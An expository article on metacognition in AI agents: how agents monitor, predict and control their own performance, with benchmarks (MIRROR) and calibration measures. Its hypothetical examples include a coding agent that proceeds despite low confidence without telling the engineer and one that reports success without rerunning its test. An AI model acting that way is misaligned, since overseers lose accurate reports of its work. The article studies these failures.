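# Metacognition and AI safety: self-monitoring, self-prediction and self-control in machine agents

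## What self-monitoring, self-prediction and self-control mean

Metacognition is the process by which a system assesses and regulates its own thinking. A student uses it when deciding which chapters to reread. Psychologists have studied metacognition in people since the 1970s. AI researchers adopted the term because software now works through long tasks with little supervision, and the people who rely on it need to know whether it will detect when it can't do a task.

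A coding agent is a program that uses an AI model to read, change and test a company's code. Suppose an engineer asks one to fix the company's online shop, which sometimes charges a customer twice. The agent reads the payment code and can follow most of it, but it hasn't found the part that handles repeated requests. It estimates that it has a 40 percent chance of fixing the fault correctly. It can start editing, ask the engineer where the missing part is, or hand the job back.

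When the agent registers that it has not found part of the code, it is self-monitoring, which means assessing the state of its own knowledge or work. The figure of 40 percent is a self-prediction, a forecast of its own performance on a task it has not yet finished or even begun. Self-control means changing what it does because of such an assessment, by checking, asking, deferring or stopping. An agent that goes ahead on a high estimate has self-control only if it would have acted differently on a low one, for example by asking, whether or not it succeeds.

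### Language models and agents

The model inside a coding agent is usually a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of text one word or fragment at a time. By itself, it takes in text and produces text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code around it. The harness composes the model's prompts, calls tools such as a search engine or a code runner, tracks the state of the work, and repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task ends. In the shop example, the model outputs a request for a file, the harness fetches the file and adds its contents to the next prompt, the model proposes an edit, and the harness runs the tests.

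An agent that works this way needs information about itself that a program answering single questions can do without. Van Duijn and colleagues mention what the agent doesn't know, when it needs to check a fact, how much effort a task will probably take, and when the task is actually finished.

### The model from psychology

The developmental psychologist John Flavell gave the first broad account of metacognition in 1979. He distinguished metacognitive knowledge, which is what people know about their own minds and abilities, from metacognitive experiences, which arise while they work, such as a sudden sense of not having understood a sentence. The coding agent could have either without the other. It might already contain the information that it does badly on faults involving repeated requests, or it might produce a warning signal during this repair. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026),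 a framework for comparing AI systems by their cognitive abilities, applies the idea of metacognitive knowledge to any system and adds that such knowledge could be a special case of knowledge about the world.

Most later work on metacognition, in machines as well as people, builds on the framework in Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990). *Metamemory* splits cognition into an object level, the processes that do a task, and a meta level, the processes that observe and steer them. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions back down. Control can start, continue or end an action. Only the meta level contains a working model of the other level. Nelson and Narens argue that it needs this model because nothing can steer a changing process toward a goal without a model of that process.

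Their example is a college student preparing for an exam. The student first decides how well each item must be learned, allowing for some forgetting before the test. After studying an item, the student judges how well they have learned it and compares that judgment with the target. If the judgment falls short, the student studies the item more, perhaps with a different strategy, and judges again, stopping when the judgment reaches the target. Because the decision to stop depends only on this judgment and not on the student's actual memory, a student who overestimates their learning will stop too early even if every other part of the loop works.

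Nelson and Narens treat monitoring and control as logically independent because controlling a system does not in itself provide information about it, just as speaking into a telephone handset does not let the speaker hear the other end. They also describe cases where part of this structure is missing. A "spylike" mechanism receives information about a system but has no power over it. Two department chairmen who discuss their departments exchange information, but neither is the meta level of the other.

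Nelson and Narens were wary of what people report about themselves. They studied introspection as someone in optics might study a telescope, to find out where it distorts, rather than looking through it as an astronomer does. In one of their early experiments, people studied pairs of numbers and words once, then judged which of the words they would later recognize. The judgments were very consistent from one occasion to the next but had almost no value as predictions. Nelson and Narens eventually concluded that a single exposure had left too little in long-term memory to monitor. Self-reports can therefore be consistent but wrong, and that caution applies to any machine that reports its own confidence.

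### Why prediction gets a level of its own

In this psychological scheme, prediction is a kind of monitoring that concerns future performance, unlike confidence in an answer already given. Nelson and Narens name three such predictive judgments. An ease-of-learning judgment is made before study, about how hard the material will be to learn. In a judgment of learning, the person predicts whether they will still remember at the test what they can recall now. A feeling of knowing concerns something the person cannot recall now but expects to recognize or remember later. The three judgments do not correlate highly with one another, so Nelson and Narens suspected that they draw on different aspects of memory.

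One reason to separate prediction from the rest of monitoring in work on agents is timing. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out that an agent must know when not to act if failure would have serious consequences, and that even attempting a long task uses resources. The agent therefore needs an estimate of whether it will succeed before it starts, and must update that estimate as it works. The paper calls an estimate made before the attempt in-advance confidence, and contrasts it with after-the-fact confidence, where a model produces an answer and then rates it. The coding agent can reread and test a repair once it has written one, but beforehand it has only the description of the fault, the code it has read so far, and whatever information it has about its own abilities.

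The other reason is that long tasks combine many steps and skills. Suppose the repair takes five steps, and the agent correctly gives itself a 90 percent chance on each. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. An agent that reported 90 percent for the whole repair would be badly overconfident, even though it had assessed each step correctly. It may also have failed to foresee a sixth step. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a set of tests for language models, accordingly treats predicting performance on multi-skill tasks as a separate level. This level is above two others, which concern self-knowledge within a subject and its transfer to other subjects, and below "adaptive self-regulation", which corresponds to self-control.

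Other researchers divide the field differently. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, list self-monitoring, self-evaluation, self-control and self-adaptation. In their scheme, evaluation means working out what a monitored signal implies for the task, and adaptation means applying the lesson to later behavior. Forecasting is not a separate category. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review of the field, find no agreed definition for language models, and note that many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model comments on its output and revises it. The division into monitoring, prediction and control is therefore a choice. It seems sensible when someone must decide whether to leave a task to an agent, since they usually have to decide before there is any work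 to inspect.

### Consciousness, situational awareness and ordinary error checking

None of these terms implies that a machine has experiences. Ji and colleagues define metacognition in AI as a functional capacity and explicitly exclude conscious introspection and subjective awareness. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise hold that metacognition can in principle exist without consciousness. The machine counterpart of Flavell's "metacognitive experience", which in a person may be a felt doubt, is a signal that varies with the chance of being wrong, whether or not the machine feels anything. If a coding agent writes "I am not sure this is right", the functional questions are whether such words appear more often when the repair is wrong and whether they affect what the agent does next. Researchers already study animals this way, since animals cannot report on themselves. In *AI Awareness*, Li,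 Shi and colleagues (2025) describe pigeons that seek out extra information when it makes a discrimination task easier. This behavior may suggest that the birds monitor what they know, though the evidence depends on how researchers interpret it.

Situational awareness is also a separate matter. In AI research it usually means a model's knowledge of what it is and where it runs, for example that it is a language model, or that its current task is a test. A coding agent could know all of this without having a useful estimate of whether it can repair the payment fault, or have a good estimate without knowing which company built it. Li and colleagues instead use "situational awareness" for a system's grasp of its surroundings, and "self-awareness" for knowledge of its own identity and limits.

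Metacognitive monitoring is harder to distinguish from ordinary error checking. When a compiler (the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) rejects a line, it assesses the code, but the rejection carries no information about how well the agent understands the task. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a subsystem that supervises operating parameters and reports errors. This monitoring is passive if the subsystem cannot use its own evaluation to change what the car does. Ji and colleagues give a similar general condition, that monitoring is metacognitive only when its result is available for evaluation or control.

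An agent's harness complicates this because it can contain its own checkers. Van Duijn and colleagues describe search agents with separate monitors that detect when the retrieved material and the agent's reasoning become inconsistent, and trigger a correction. They suggest that metacognition may arise in a system as a whole rather than within a single model. On that view, whether an agent monitors itself depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If a monitor tracks the agent's reasoning and its signal changes the next step, the agent monitors itself, even if the language model inside it does not. A test report that an engineer reads the next morning does not count as self-monitoring, because it does not feed back into the agent's next step.

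### How the levels come apart

A system, like a person, can do well at one level and badly at another. Zortea, de Jou and de Salles (2019), in *Memory monitoring and memory control in chronic stroke patients*, gave 20 patients and 20 healthy people a list of 20 word pairs to learn. Participants then saw the first word of each pair and rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they were to remember the second. After a memory test, they restudied ten of the pairs at their own pace. Healthy participants tended to use their monitoring to guide this study, spending longer on the pairs they had rated as harder to remember.

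Two patients, R4 and R5, failed at monitoring. Their ratings matched their actual recall very poorly, yet they divided their restudy time according to those ratings, much as healthy people did. Patient L5 had the opposite trouble. Her ratings were accurate, but she did not base her study time on them, and in fact gave more time to the pairs she had judged easier. These are three individuals and ten restudied pairs each, so the result shows that monitoring and control can separate in people and says little about how often they do. (The ratings were forecasts in form, but of material the patients had just studied and would face again within minutes, which makes them closer to a reading of present memory than to a forecast of a long task.)

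People without brain injuries can also mispredict their own performance. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which people could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would get 100 percent on the coming test. They got 49 percent. If they followed the instructions, they stopped studying when they expected a perfect score, and their predictions were far too high. But some may have stopped because they were tired of studying, and Nelson and Narens wanted the role of motivation explored further.

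Agents can fail in the same ways. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes criteria for evaluating language-model agents, identifies one failure as Nelson and Narens's case of monitoring without control. Wang calls it the knowing-doing gap, in which an agent has information about its own limits but does not act on it. The coding agent would show this gap if it estimated a 40 percent chance of success and then rewrote the payment code anyway, without telling the engineer.

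## Why the three levels were proposed as a test of reliability

If the coding agent rewrites the payment code with only a 40 percent chance of success and fails, the engineer may not find out until customers complain. If it hands the job back with a warning instead, the company loses a few minutes. Most benchmarks for agents score both outcomes as one uncompleted task. Researchers who want to test self-monitoring, self-prediction and self-control argue that the difference matters to anyone deciding how far to trust an agent.

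### What a success rate hides

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument by comparison with fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers study how a system fails as well as how often. Suppose two agents each complete 60 percent of their tasks. The first fails on the same recognizable tasks every time, so its users can send those elsewhere, but users of the second have to check everything because it fails on a different set at each attempt.

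One of their real cases is an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The chatbot gave no sign of uncertainty and could not pass the question to a more authoritative source.

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to small changes in the task or its surroundings, predictability, and safety (limits on the damage when something goes wrong). Self-assessment falls under predictability, which covers whether users can infer from an agent's confidence when it is likely to fail. The three levels therefore cover only part of reliability. An agent could assess itself very well and still fail when a request is rephrased. However, the scheme's measures of predictability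 cover only the confidence signal, not whether the agent acted on it.

The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They ran each task five times and asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing. Overall reliability improved only slightly over this period, far less than accuracy did. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures, generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, and the team used a single harness for each benchmark, so other agents built on the same models might behave differently.

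Rabanser and colleagues accept that all of this would be unnecessary for an agent that never failed, since it could always report certainty and be right. But they argue that agents are far from that point on realistic tasks, and they expect harder benchmarks to keep it that way as models improve. The remaining failures matter more when nobody is checking the agent's work. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but still be unfit to run unattended.

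Accuracy can also be a misleading measure when a person and an AI system decide together. Liu and colleagues review theoretical work in which a less accurate system improves the joint decision. Its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so the person knows when to overrule it.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* turns the general argument into a prediction that agents with the same overall score should fail in different ways in use if they differ on five criteria, including metacognitive monitoring. In the paper's example, a coding agent fixes a faulty comparison, accidentally restores the fault in a later edit, and reports success without rerunning the test. Each step could look reasonable by itself. The prediction is still a hypothesis, because the paper leaves the experiment to later work and its sample profiles are estimates.

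### Silent failures as a product

A short calculation shows how the levels combine. The numbers are made up for illustration. Let F be the share of tasks that an agent would fail if it went ahead. It flags a failing task with chance d, and when it has raised a flag it acts on it, by checking, asking or stopping, with chance c. It therefore catches a failing task with chance d × c. A silent failure is a failed task on which the agent went ahead without warning, asking or stopping, and the share of all tasks that end this way is

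S = F(1 − dc).

With F = 0.4 and d = c = 0.5, S is 0.30, or 30 tasks in 100. Raising d alone to 0.9 lowers S to 0.22, and raising both d and c to 0.9 lowers it to 0.076. If c stays at 0.5, even perfect detection leaves S at 0.20. An agent that kept d and c at 0.5 would have to cut its failure rate from 40 percent to about 10 percent to reach 0.076 through competence alone.

The product also shows why evaluators would want to measure the levels separately. An agent with d = 0.9 and c = 0.5 has the same silent-failure rate, 0.22, as an agent with d = 0.5 and c = 0.9. The first agent often fails to act on its own warnings, while the second often has no warning to act on. Better confidence estimates would help the second agent a lot and the first very little, but an evaluator who counted only silent failures could not tell the two agents apart.

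Self-monitoring and self-prediction both contribute to d, and their timing matters. A flag that the coding agent raises before changing the shop's live payment system can prevent double charges, while a flag raised the next day can only limit them. For tasks with lasting effects, d should count only flags that come early enough to be useful.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If f is the chance that the agent flags a task it would have completed, it needlessly interrupts a share (1 − F)fc of all tasks, or about 16 in every hundred when F = 0.4, f = 0.3 and c = 0.9. An agent that stopped on every task would have no silent failures but would get nothing done. The formula also treats a misnamed file and a deleted database as equally serious, and counts a failure as caught even if the person who receives the question cannot answer it.

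For this reason, *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) measures usefulness and restraint on the same runs. Fo, an agent with added instructions and checks, completed 71 percent of everyday errands. On runs designed to test whether it would do something the user had not agreed to, it kept the user's trust 94 percent of the time. Base models without the additions completed 50 to 64 percent of errands and kept trust 59 to 75 percent of the time. The study seems to come from Fo's developers, so its ranking should be treated with caution. Still, restraint improved in this example with no visible loss of completed work, which a completion rate alone could not have shown.

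### What the proposals count as a level

The idea of judging a machine by how it manages its own reasoning comes from several sources, which divide the subject differently. Besides older work on metareasoning, the main proposals are *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), *Harnessing Metacognition for Safe and Responsible AI* (Walker, Haase and colleagues, 2025), and the schemes of Wang and of Ji and colleagues.

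| Proposal | Levels or parts | What orders them | What evaluators would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metareasoning | Reasoning about a task; reasoning about that reasoning | Which one controls the other | Whether further computation is worth its cost |
| Johnson and colleagues | Object-level strategies; metacognitive strategies | Which one manages the other | The quality of the reasoning as well as the result |
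| Walker and colleagues | Knowledge of one's own abilities; regulation through planning, monitoring, control and evaluation | Mainly the stages of a task | The effect of added metacognition in real applications, with no specific test |
| Ji and colleagues | Functions, procedures and setting of use | Three views of one system, with feedback between them | Whether a warning is valid, leads to useful action and makes sense to its users |
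| Wang | Single-skill self-knowledge, transfer, prediction on combined tasks, self-regulation | "Increasing cognitive complexity" | Gaps between expected and actual performance; confident failures |

Metareasoning began as the problem of how a program should use limited computing resources. Ji and colleagues recount that Russell and Wefald's papers of 1989 and 1991 dealt with how to weigh the value of a computation against the time and resources it uses, and how to control computation accordingly. A chess program, for example, must decide whether another minute of search is likely to improve its move enough to justify the delay. Cox and others later extended the idea to programs that monitor their own reasoning, detect anomalies and recover from failures. This brought the subject closer to reliability, because a program can use its time efficiently and still give a wrong answer without warning.

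Johnson and colleagues start from human wisdom, which they describe as skill with problems that cannot be solved by calculation. Object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, suggest what to do. People use metacognitive strategies to obtain missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the outcome makes sense. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. "Trust your own judgment" and "trust the person who knows more" are both sensible rules, and the cardiologist's skill is recognizing which one applies.

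They suggest testing AI systems for this with detailed, unfamiliar dilemmas and having people score the systems' reasoning against criteria set beforehand. Some of the dilemmas would concern the system's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. But a system that reasons well in writing may still act badly, and the authors note that AI systems can make up false explanations of their outputs. They also hold that no test can replace real-world experience, and they want autonomous systems introduced slowly.

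They argue that metacognition would improve safety because calibrated confidence would direct attention to the most likely risks, a model of its own abilities would help a system anticipate failures, and continual monitoring would help it recognize dangerous moments. This is close to a case for the three levels, but it rests largely on analogy with people. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop*, which also argues for metacognition, concedes that catching errors better would make AI systems more capable in general.

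Walker and colleagues' proposal follows the stages of a task: the system plans, monitors its progress, adjusts, and then evaluates the result and records what it learned about its strengths and weaknesses. A number called "mood" rises after successes and falls after failures, and a higher mood makes the system act more boldly. They prove that the factor through which mood affects decisions always stays between 0 and 1, but this is true of any S-shaped function of the kind they use and does not show that the decisions are good. A coding agent that had just made ten easy repairs would approach a hard one too boldly unless something else in the system lowered its confidence. Walker and colleagues report no experiments but call for them.

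Ji and colleagues place monitoring, evaluation, control and adaptation on the first level, as functions that a system should serve. The second level consists of the procedures that carry them out, and the third is the setting in which people use the results. When an automated system refuses someone a loan, a program may correctly calculate that a higher income would have changed the decision, yet its advice is useless if the applicant has no way to earn more. Similarly, if the coding agent writes its doubts in a log that nobody reads, the failure goes unnoticed even if its monitoring and its decision to raise the matter were sound.

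### MIRROR's four levels

Wang's benchmark is the closest to the division into self-monitoring, self-prediction and self-control, and it is the only recent proposal with a large set of measurements. Its levels run from 0 to 3.

Level 0, "atomic self-knowledge", is a model's ability to estimate its chance of correctly answering a given question in a given subject. Wang tests models on 5,000 questions in eight subjects, using five formats. In one format, models bet points on their answers. In three others, they can decline to answer, choose between an easier and a harder question, or pass the question to a tool or a person. In the fifth, they answer freely, and Wang uses hedging words as a signal of their confidence. Using several formats guards against a result that depends on one way of asking.

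Level 1 tests whether this self-knowledge transfers to tasks that need a skill without naming it. For instance, a model that is weak at arithmetic should be less confident about a history question that requires subtracting dates. Wang correlates a model's accuracy in each subject with its confidence on such tasks but ignores the sign of the correlation, so a model that was more confident where it was weaker would also count as showing transfer.

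At level 2 the model forecasts its success on a task that combines two subjects. The main measure, the Compositional Calibration Error, is the extra forecasting error that the combination brings, averaged over tasks:

CCE = average of ( |p_ab − A_ab| − |p_a − A_a| ).

Here p is predicted accuracy, A is actual accuracy, ab marks the combined task, and a marks its main subject alone. Suppose a model predicts 80 percent on combined tasks and achieves 50, and predicts 75 percent on the main subject and achieves 65. The errors are 0.30 and 0.10, so the CCE is 0.20. A CCE of zero would mean that combining the subjects made the model's forecasts no worse.

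Level 3, adaptive self-regulation, concerns whether self-knowledge changes what the model does. Its experiments cover responses to feedback, misleading framing and flawed premises, and include agent-style tasks in which the model can do the work itself or pass it on. For these tasks, Wang computes a Confident Failure Rate, the share of task components in the model's weak subjects that it handled alone and got wrong. This is nearly the S of the formula above, restricted to weak subjects. Because the rate combines F, d and c into one number, Wang varies the information the model has about its own scores and who makes the final decision, to find out which of the three is responsible for the failures.

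One level 0 measure, the "MIRROR gap", is harder to defend. It is the average absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it answers freely. Wang treats the positive gap in every model as a sign of universal overconfidence, but an absolute difference can't be negative, and both quantities measure accuracy, not confidence. A model could have a large gap because the betting format improved its answers. Wang reports a control experiment for such format effects and also gives standard calibration scores, which are better evidence for level 0 because they compare confidence with results.

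### A ladder or a loop

Wang's ordering of the levels by complexity does not strictly require a system to master one level before the next, although the numbering suggests it. Nelson and Narens's older theory instead treats monitoring and control as a loop, and Liu and colleagues describe them in the same way. For Ji and colleagues, adaptation changes the state from which the next round of monitoring starts.

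Two of the stroke patients in the study by Zortea, de Jou and de Salles had control without accurate monitoring, which is evidence against a strict ladder in people. MIRROR offers a less direct test. If the levels form a ladder, better self-knowledge should reduce confident failures at least somewhat. In an analysis planned in advance, Wang found that the MIRROR gap did not predict confident failures beyond what raw accuracy predicted (partial correlation −0.044, p = 0.557). This could be because c is close to zero. In the formula, dc would then also be close to zero, and silent failures would depend almost entirely on F, however good the agent's self-knowledge is. But the result could equally arise because the gap is a weak measure of self-knowledge, so it is poor evidence for either view.

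Self-prediction is better described as part of a loop than as one level in a hierarchy. The coding agent might begin with a 40 percent estimate, raise it to 70 when it finds the missing file, and lower it to 20 when a test fails for a reason it can't explain. Each forecast depends on the latest monitoring and affects what the agent does next, which gives it something new to monitor. A single forecast made before the task begins captures only the first pass through this loop.

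The idea of a ladder is still partly right, because control is of little use without information. Suppose an agent with a failure rate of F = 0.4 flags half its tasks at random and stops whenever it raises a flag. Its silent failures fall from 0.40 to 0.20, but out of every 100 tasks it also abandons 30 that it would have completed. Useful control requires monitoring that can distinguish tasks the agent is likely to complete from those it is likely to fail, whereas monitoring can be accurate even if the agent never acts on it. An evaluator can therefore infer little about control from a good monitoring result, and an agent that often stops may be unable to tell when it should.

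### Whether one word can cover all this

The other main objection is that "metacognition" has come to mean too many things to unify the work. Liu and colleagues collect several different definitions. One research group uses "metacognitive confidence" for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Another defines "meta-reflection" as maintaining performance by changing strategy when a task's demands change. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of language-model abilities, lists eight skills under metacognition, including critical thinking, beliefs about the nature of knowledge, and the regulation of thinking in groups.

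Definitions of metacognition differ in other ways too. Li and colleagues treat self-awareness, including knowledge of one's own limits, as distinct from metacognition, although most other authors would call such knowledge a central case of it. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) describes the field as the study of AI systems that can "self-monitor and/or regulate resources". Because of the "or", this definition would include a system that monitors itself but never acts on the result, and one that allocates computing time by a fixed rule.

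A common name would be easier to justify if the abilities were correlated. Liu and colleagues treat how far they carry over from one kind of task to another as an open question, and Wang finds little transfer from one subject to another. If the abilities mostly don't carry over, an overall "metacognition score" would average unrelated things, and a good score in one area would be weak evidence of how far to trust the agent in another.

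Ji and colleagues agree that the term becomes unstable when it covers such varied work. They reply that this work addresses parts of one problem, how a system can govern its own activity, and that separating functions, procedures and settings would show how the parts relate. They cite their functional definition in response to the charge that using the word means treating machines as people. They also reject the idea that metacognition must be slow and effortful deliberation, since a system that regulates itself well can save effort by stopping early.

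They are less convincing on the worry that metacognition will expand without limit once it includes interfaces, workflows and institutions. They answer that a further layer, which regulates the regulation, can keep it within bounds. That might limit how much checking a system does, but it doesn't settle which checks count as the system's own. If an engineer reviews every repair, for example, the company's shop may have few silent failures even though the agent has no self-control. To find out whether the agent can work without the engineer, an evaluator has to leave the engineer out of d and c.

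## Measuring whether an agent knows what it knows

The coding agent has finished its repair and reports that it is 90 percent sure the double charges will stop. To find out how reliable such reports are, an evaluator needs to record how confident the agent was on each of many tasks and whether it succeeded. Errors in either record can distort the result, and published studies contain examples of both.

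### Getting a confidence signal

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works with any model that produces text, but van Duijn and colleagues report that the numbers are mostly too high. They are also coarse. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compared several scales. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, more than 75 percent of responses on the usual scale fell on three values, while a scale of 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings.

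An evaluator can avoid asking by using the probabilities that a language model computes for each token, the word or fragment it might produce next. A common measure for an answer of L tokens is the average log-probability,

(1/L) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token L)],

where each p depends on the text so far. This gives a fine-grained number, but it reflects wording as well as content. If a model could phrase a correct answer in ten equally good ways, each phrasing has a fairly low probability. Some companies also keep these probabilities private.

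An evaluator can estimate an agent's confidence from its text alone by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and checking how often the answers agree. Methods that use "semantic entropy" group the answers by meaning and measure how widely they spread over the groups. For example, the coding agent could write ten repairs, and the evaluator could check how many of them change the code in the same way. Writing ten repairs takes ten times as much computation as writing one, and an agent that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

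Other methods infer confidence from the model's choices, such as whether it bets, skips or delegates in MIRROR. These choices are closer to the decisions an agent makes in deployment, but they also depend on the rewards on offer, which makes it harder to infer confidence from them.

### Why one format is not enough

MIRROR gives a model each question in all five formats, each time in a fresh conversation. In the opt-out format, the model gains 3 points for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gains 1 for skipping. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points on average, so it should answer when p is above 0.5. Its choice therefore shows only whether its confidence is above or below 50 percent. In another format, the model chooses between a hard question, which gains 5 points if answered correctly and loses 3 if not, and an easy one, which gains 1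 point or nothing. A model that is sure of the easy question should choose the hard one when its chance of getting the hard one right is, again, above 0.5.

The delegation format offers a calculator, a web search, an expert and a flag for human review. Its prompt mentions no penalty for using them, so a model that delegates everything isn't making a mistake. In the free-answer format, Wang uses hedging words, caveats and response length as signals.

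The betting format is the most misleading. A model stakes between 1 and 10 points, which it wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, a stake of w has an expected return of w(2p − 1) points, so it should bet 10 when p is above 0.5 and 1 when p is below. Wang rescales the bets to run from 0 to 1 and treats them as probabilities. A model that correctly estimates its chance at 60 percent and bets optimally would therefore count as completely certain. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if only an honest report gets the best expected score, and Wang acknowledges that this one is not. MIRROR's calibration errors, which range from 0.083 to 0.526, come from these bets, so they may partly measure betting strategy.

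Wang also measured how much the five formats agree about which questions are hard for a given model, using the average rank correlation over the ten pairs of formats, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Among eight models, the average ranged from −0.06 to 0.36, and only one model exceeded 0.2. Some of this disagreement must come from crude signals, since a yes-or-no choice to skip cannot rank thousands of questions finely. But the formats also reflect different habits, such as caution, readiness to use tools and hedged writing. An evaluator who tested only skipping could reach quite different conclusions about a model from one who tested only betting.

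The response format can change the answers too. In Wang's control experiment with three models, average accuracy was 57 percent for free answers, 61 percent when the models had to fill in a fixed form with a confidence rating, and 71 percent when they had to bet. Confidence measured in one format should therefore not be compared with accuracy in another.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the agent has answered five questions about the shop's code. It was right on three, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and wrong on two, with confidence 0.7 and 0.5.

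AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, compares every right answer with every wrong one. It is the share of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Here there are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, and the order is wrong in only one, where a right answer has 0.6 and a wrong one has 0.7. The AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves.)

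The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.5²) / 5 = 0.95 / 5 = 0.19.

A lower Brier score is better, and an agent that always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score is strictly proper, so an agent can't improve its expected score by reporting a probability other than the one it believes.

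Calibration means that among answers given with confidence 0.8, for example, 80 percent are right. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so evaluators sort them into bins, often ten of equal width. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, weighted by the number of answers there:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

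With ten bins, each of the five answers falls in its own bin, and the ECE is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.5)/5 = 0.38. With a single bin, it is 0.10, the difference between an average confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6. ECE therefore means little for a small sample, and evaluators need to report which bins they used.

Calibration does not imply discrimination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of an agent that is right 60 percent of the time and reports 0.6 confidence for every answer. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out errors.

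| Agent | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five answers above | 0.38 with ten bins, 0.10 with one | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Always 0.6, right 60 percent of the time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

An agent can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. For example, an agent that reports 100 percent confidence in every right answer and 99 percent in every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, despite its terrible calibration. An engineer with a record of its past results could fix this by reading "99 percent" as "wrong". Reinterpreting the numbers doesn't help with the agent that always reports 0.6, because every answer would get the same new number. Poor discrimination is therefore the more serious fault for someone deciding which work to check, although calibration still matters when the decision depends on the size of the risk.

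The two properties do not always go together in real models. *System Switch* (2026) tested five models on 600 questions about commands. Their accuracies were all between 54 and 60 percent, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. The best-calibrated models were in the middle of this AUROC range, and the two most accurate models had the least informative confidence. A pilot with 130 questions had ranked two versions of one model in the opposite order, so small tests can easily mislead.

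Even so, well-known benchmarks often report calibration as their only measure of whether a model knows what it knows. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Scale AI ranks models by accuracy and also publishes a calibration error based on their stated confidence.

An agent can also have a good AUROC without being able to pick the better of two attempts at the same task. If it is more confident on easy tasks than on hard ones, its confidence will separate successes from failures across a mixed set. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that have good overall calibration but often fail to pick the better attempt. The coding agent, for example, might recognize that a repair is hard but not which of two drafts is broken.

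### Correcting for skill at the task

AUROC tends to rise with skill at the task, because an agent that can barely tell faulty code from sound code has little evidence to base its confidence on, however well it uses that evidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) therefore recommends meta-d′, a standard measure in psychology.

It builds on d′, which measures how well someone tells two things apart. In one of their tasks, a model reads a sentence and decides whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. The hit rate is the share of altered sentences it identifies, the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences it wrongly calls altered, and

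d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Guessing gives 0.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's pattern of confidence ratings. The "M-ratio" is meta-d′ divided by d′. If meta-d′ is 1.3 for this model, its M-ratio is 1.3/2 = 0.65. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that they use only some of it.

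Servajean and Servajean tested three 2025 models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, with at least 10,000 trials per task. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC closely followed skill as measured by d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Mistral's model had a higher M-ratio when sorting spoken from written sentences than DeepSeek's model had when judging whether sentences were positive or negative, but a lower AUROC.

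An engineer who wants to know which repairs to check needs AUROC, since it measures how well the agent's confidence separates its correct repairs from its incorrect ones. The M-ratio is more useful to a researcher who wants to compare self-monitoring in agents that differ in skill level.

Meta-d′ needs a choice between two alternatives, which most questions put to an agent do not provide. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, originally calculated M-ratios for open-ended trivia questions and later withdrew them. Without a two-way choice, d′ and meta-d′ both came from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forced their ratio close to 1. The corrected paper instead measures

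information in confidence about correctness / total uncertainty about correctness.

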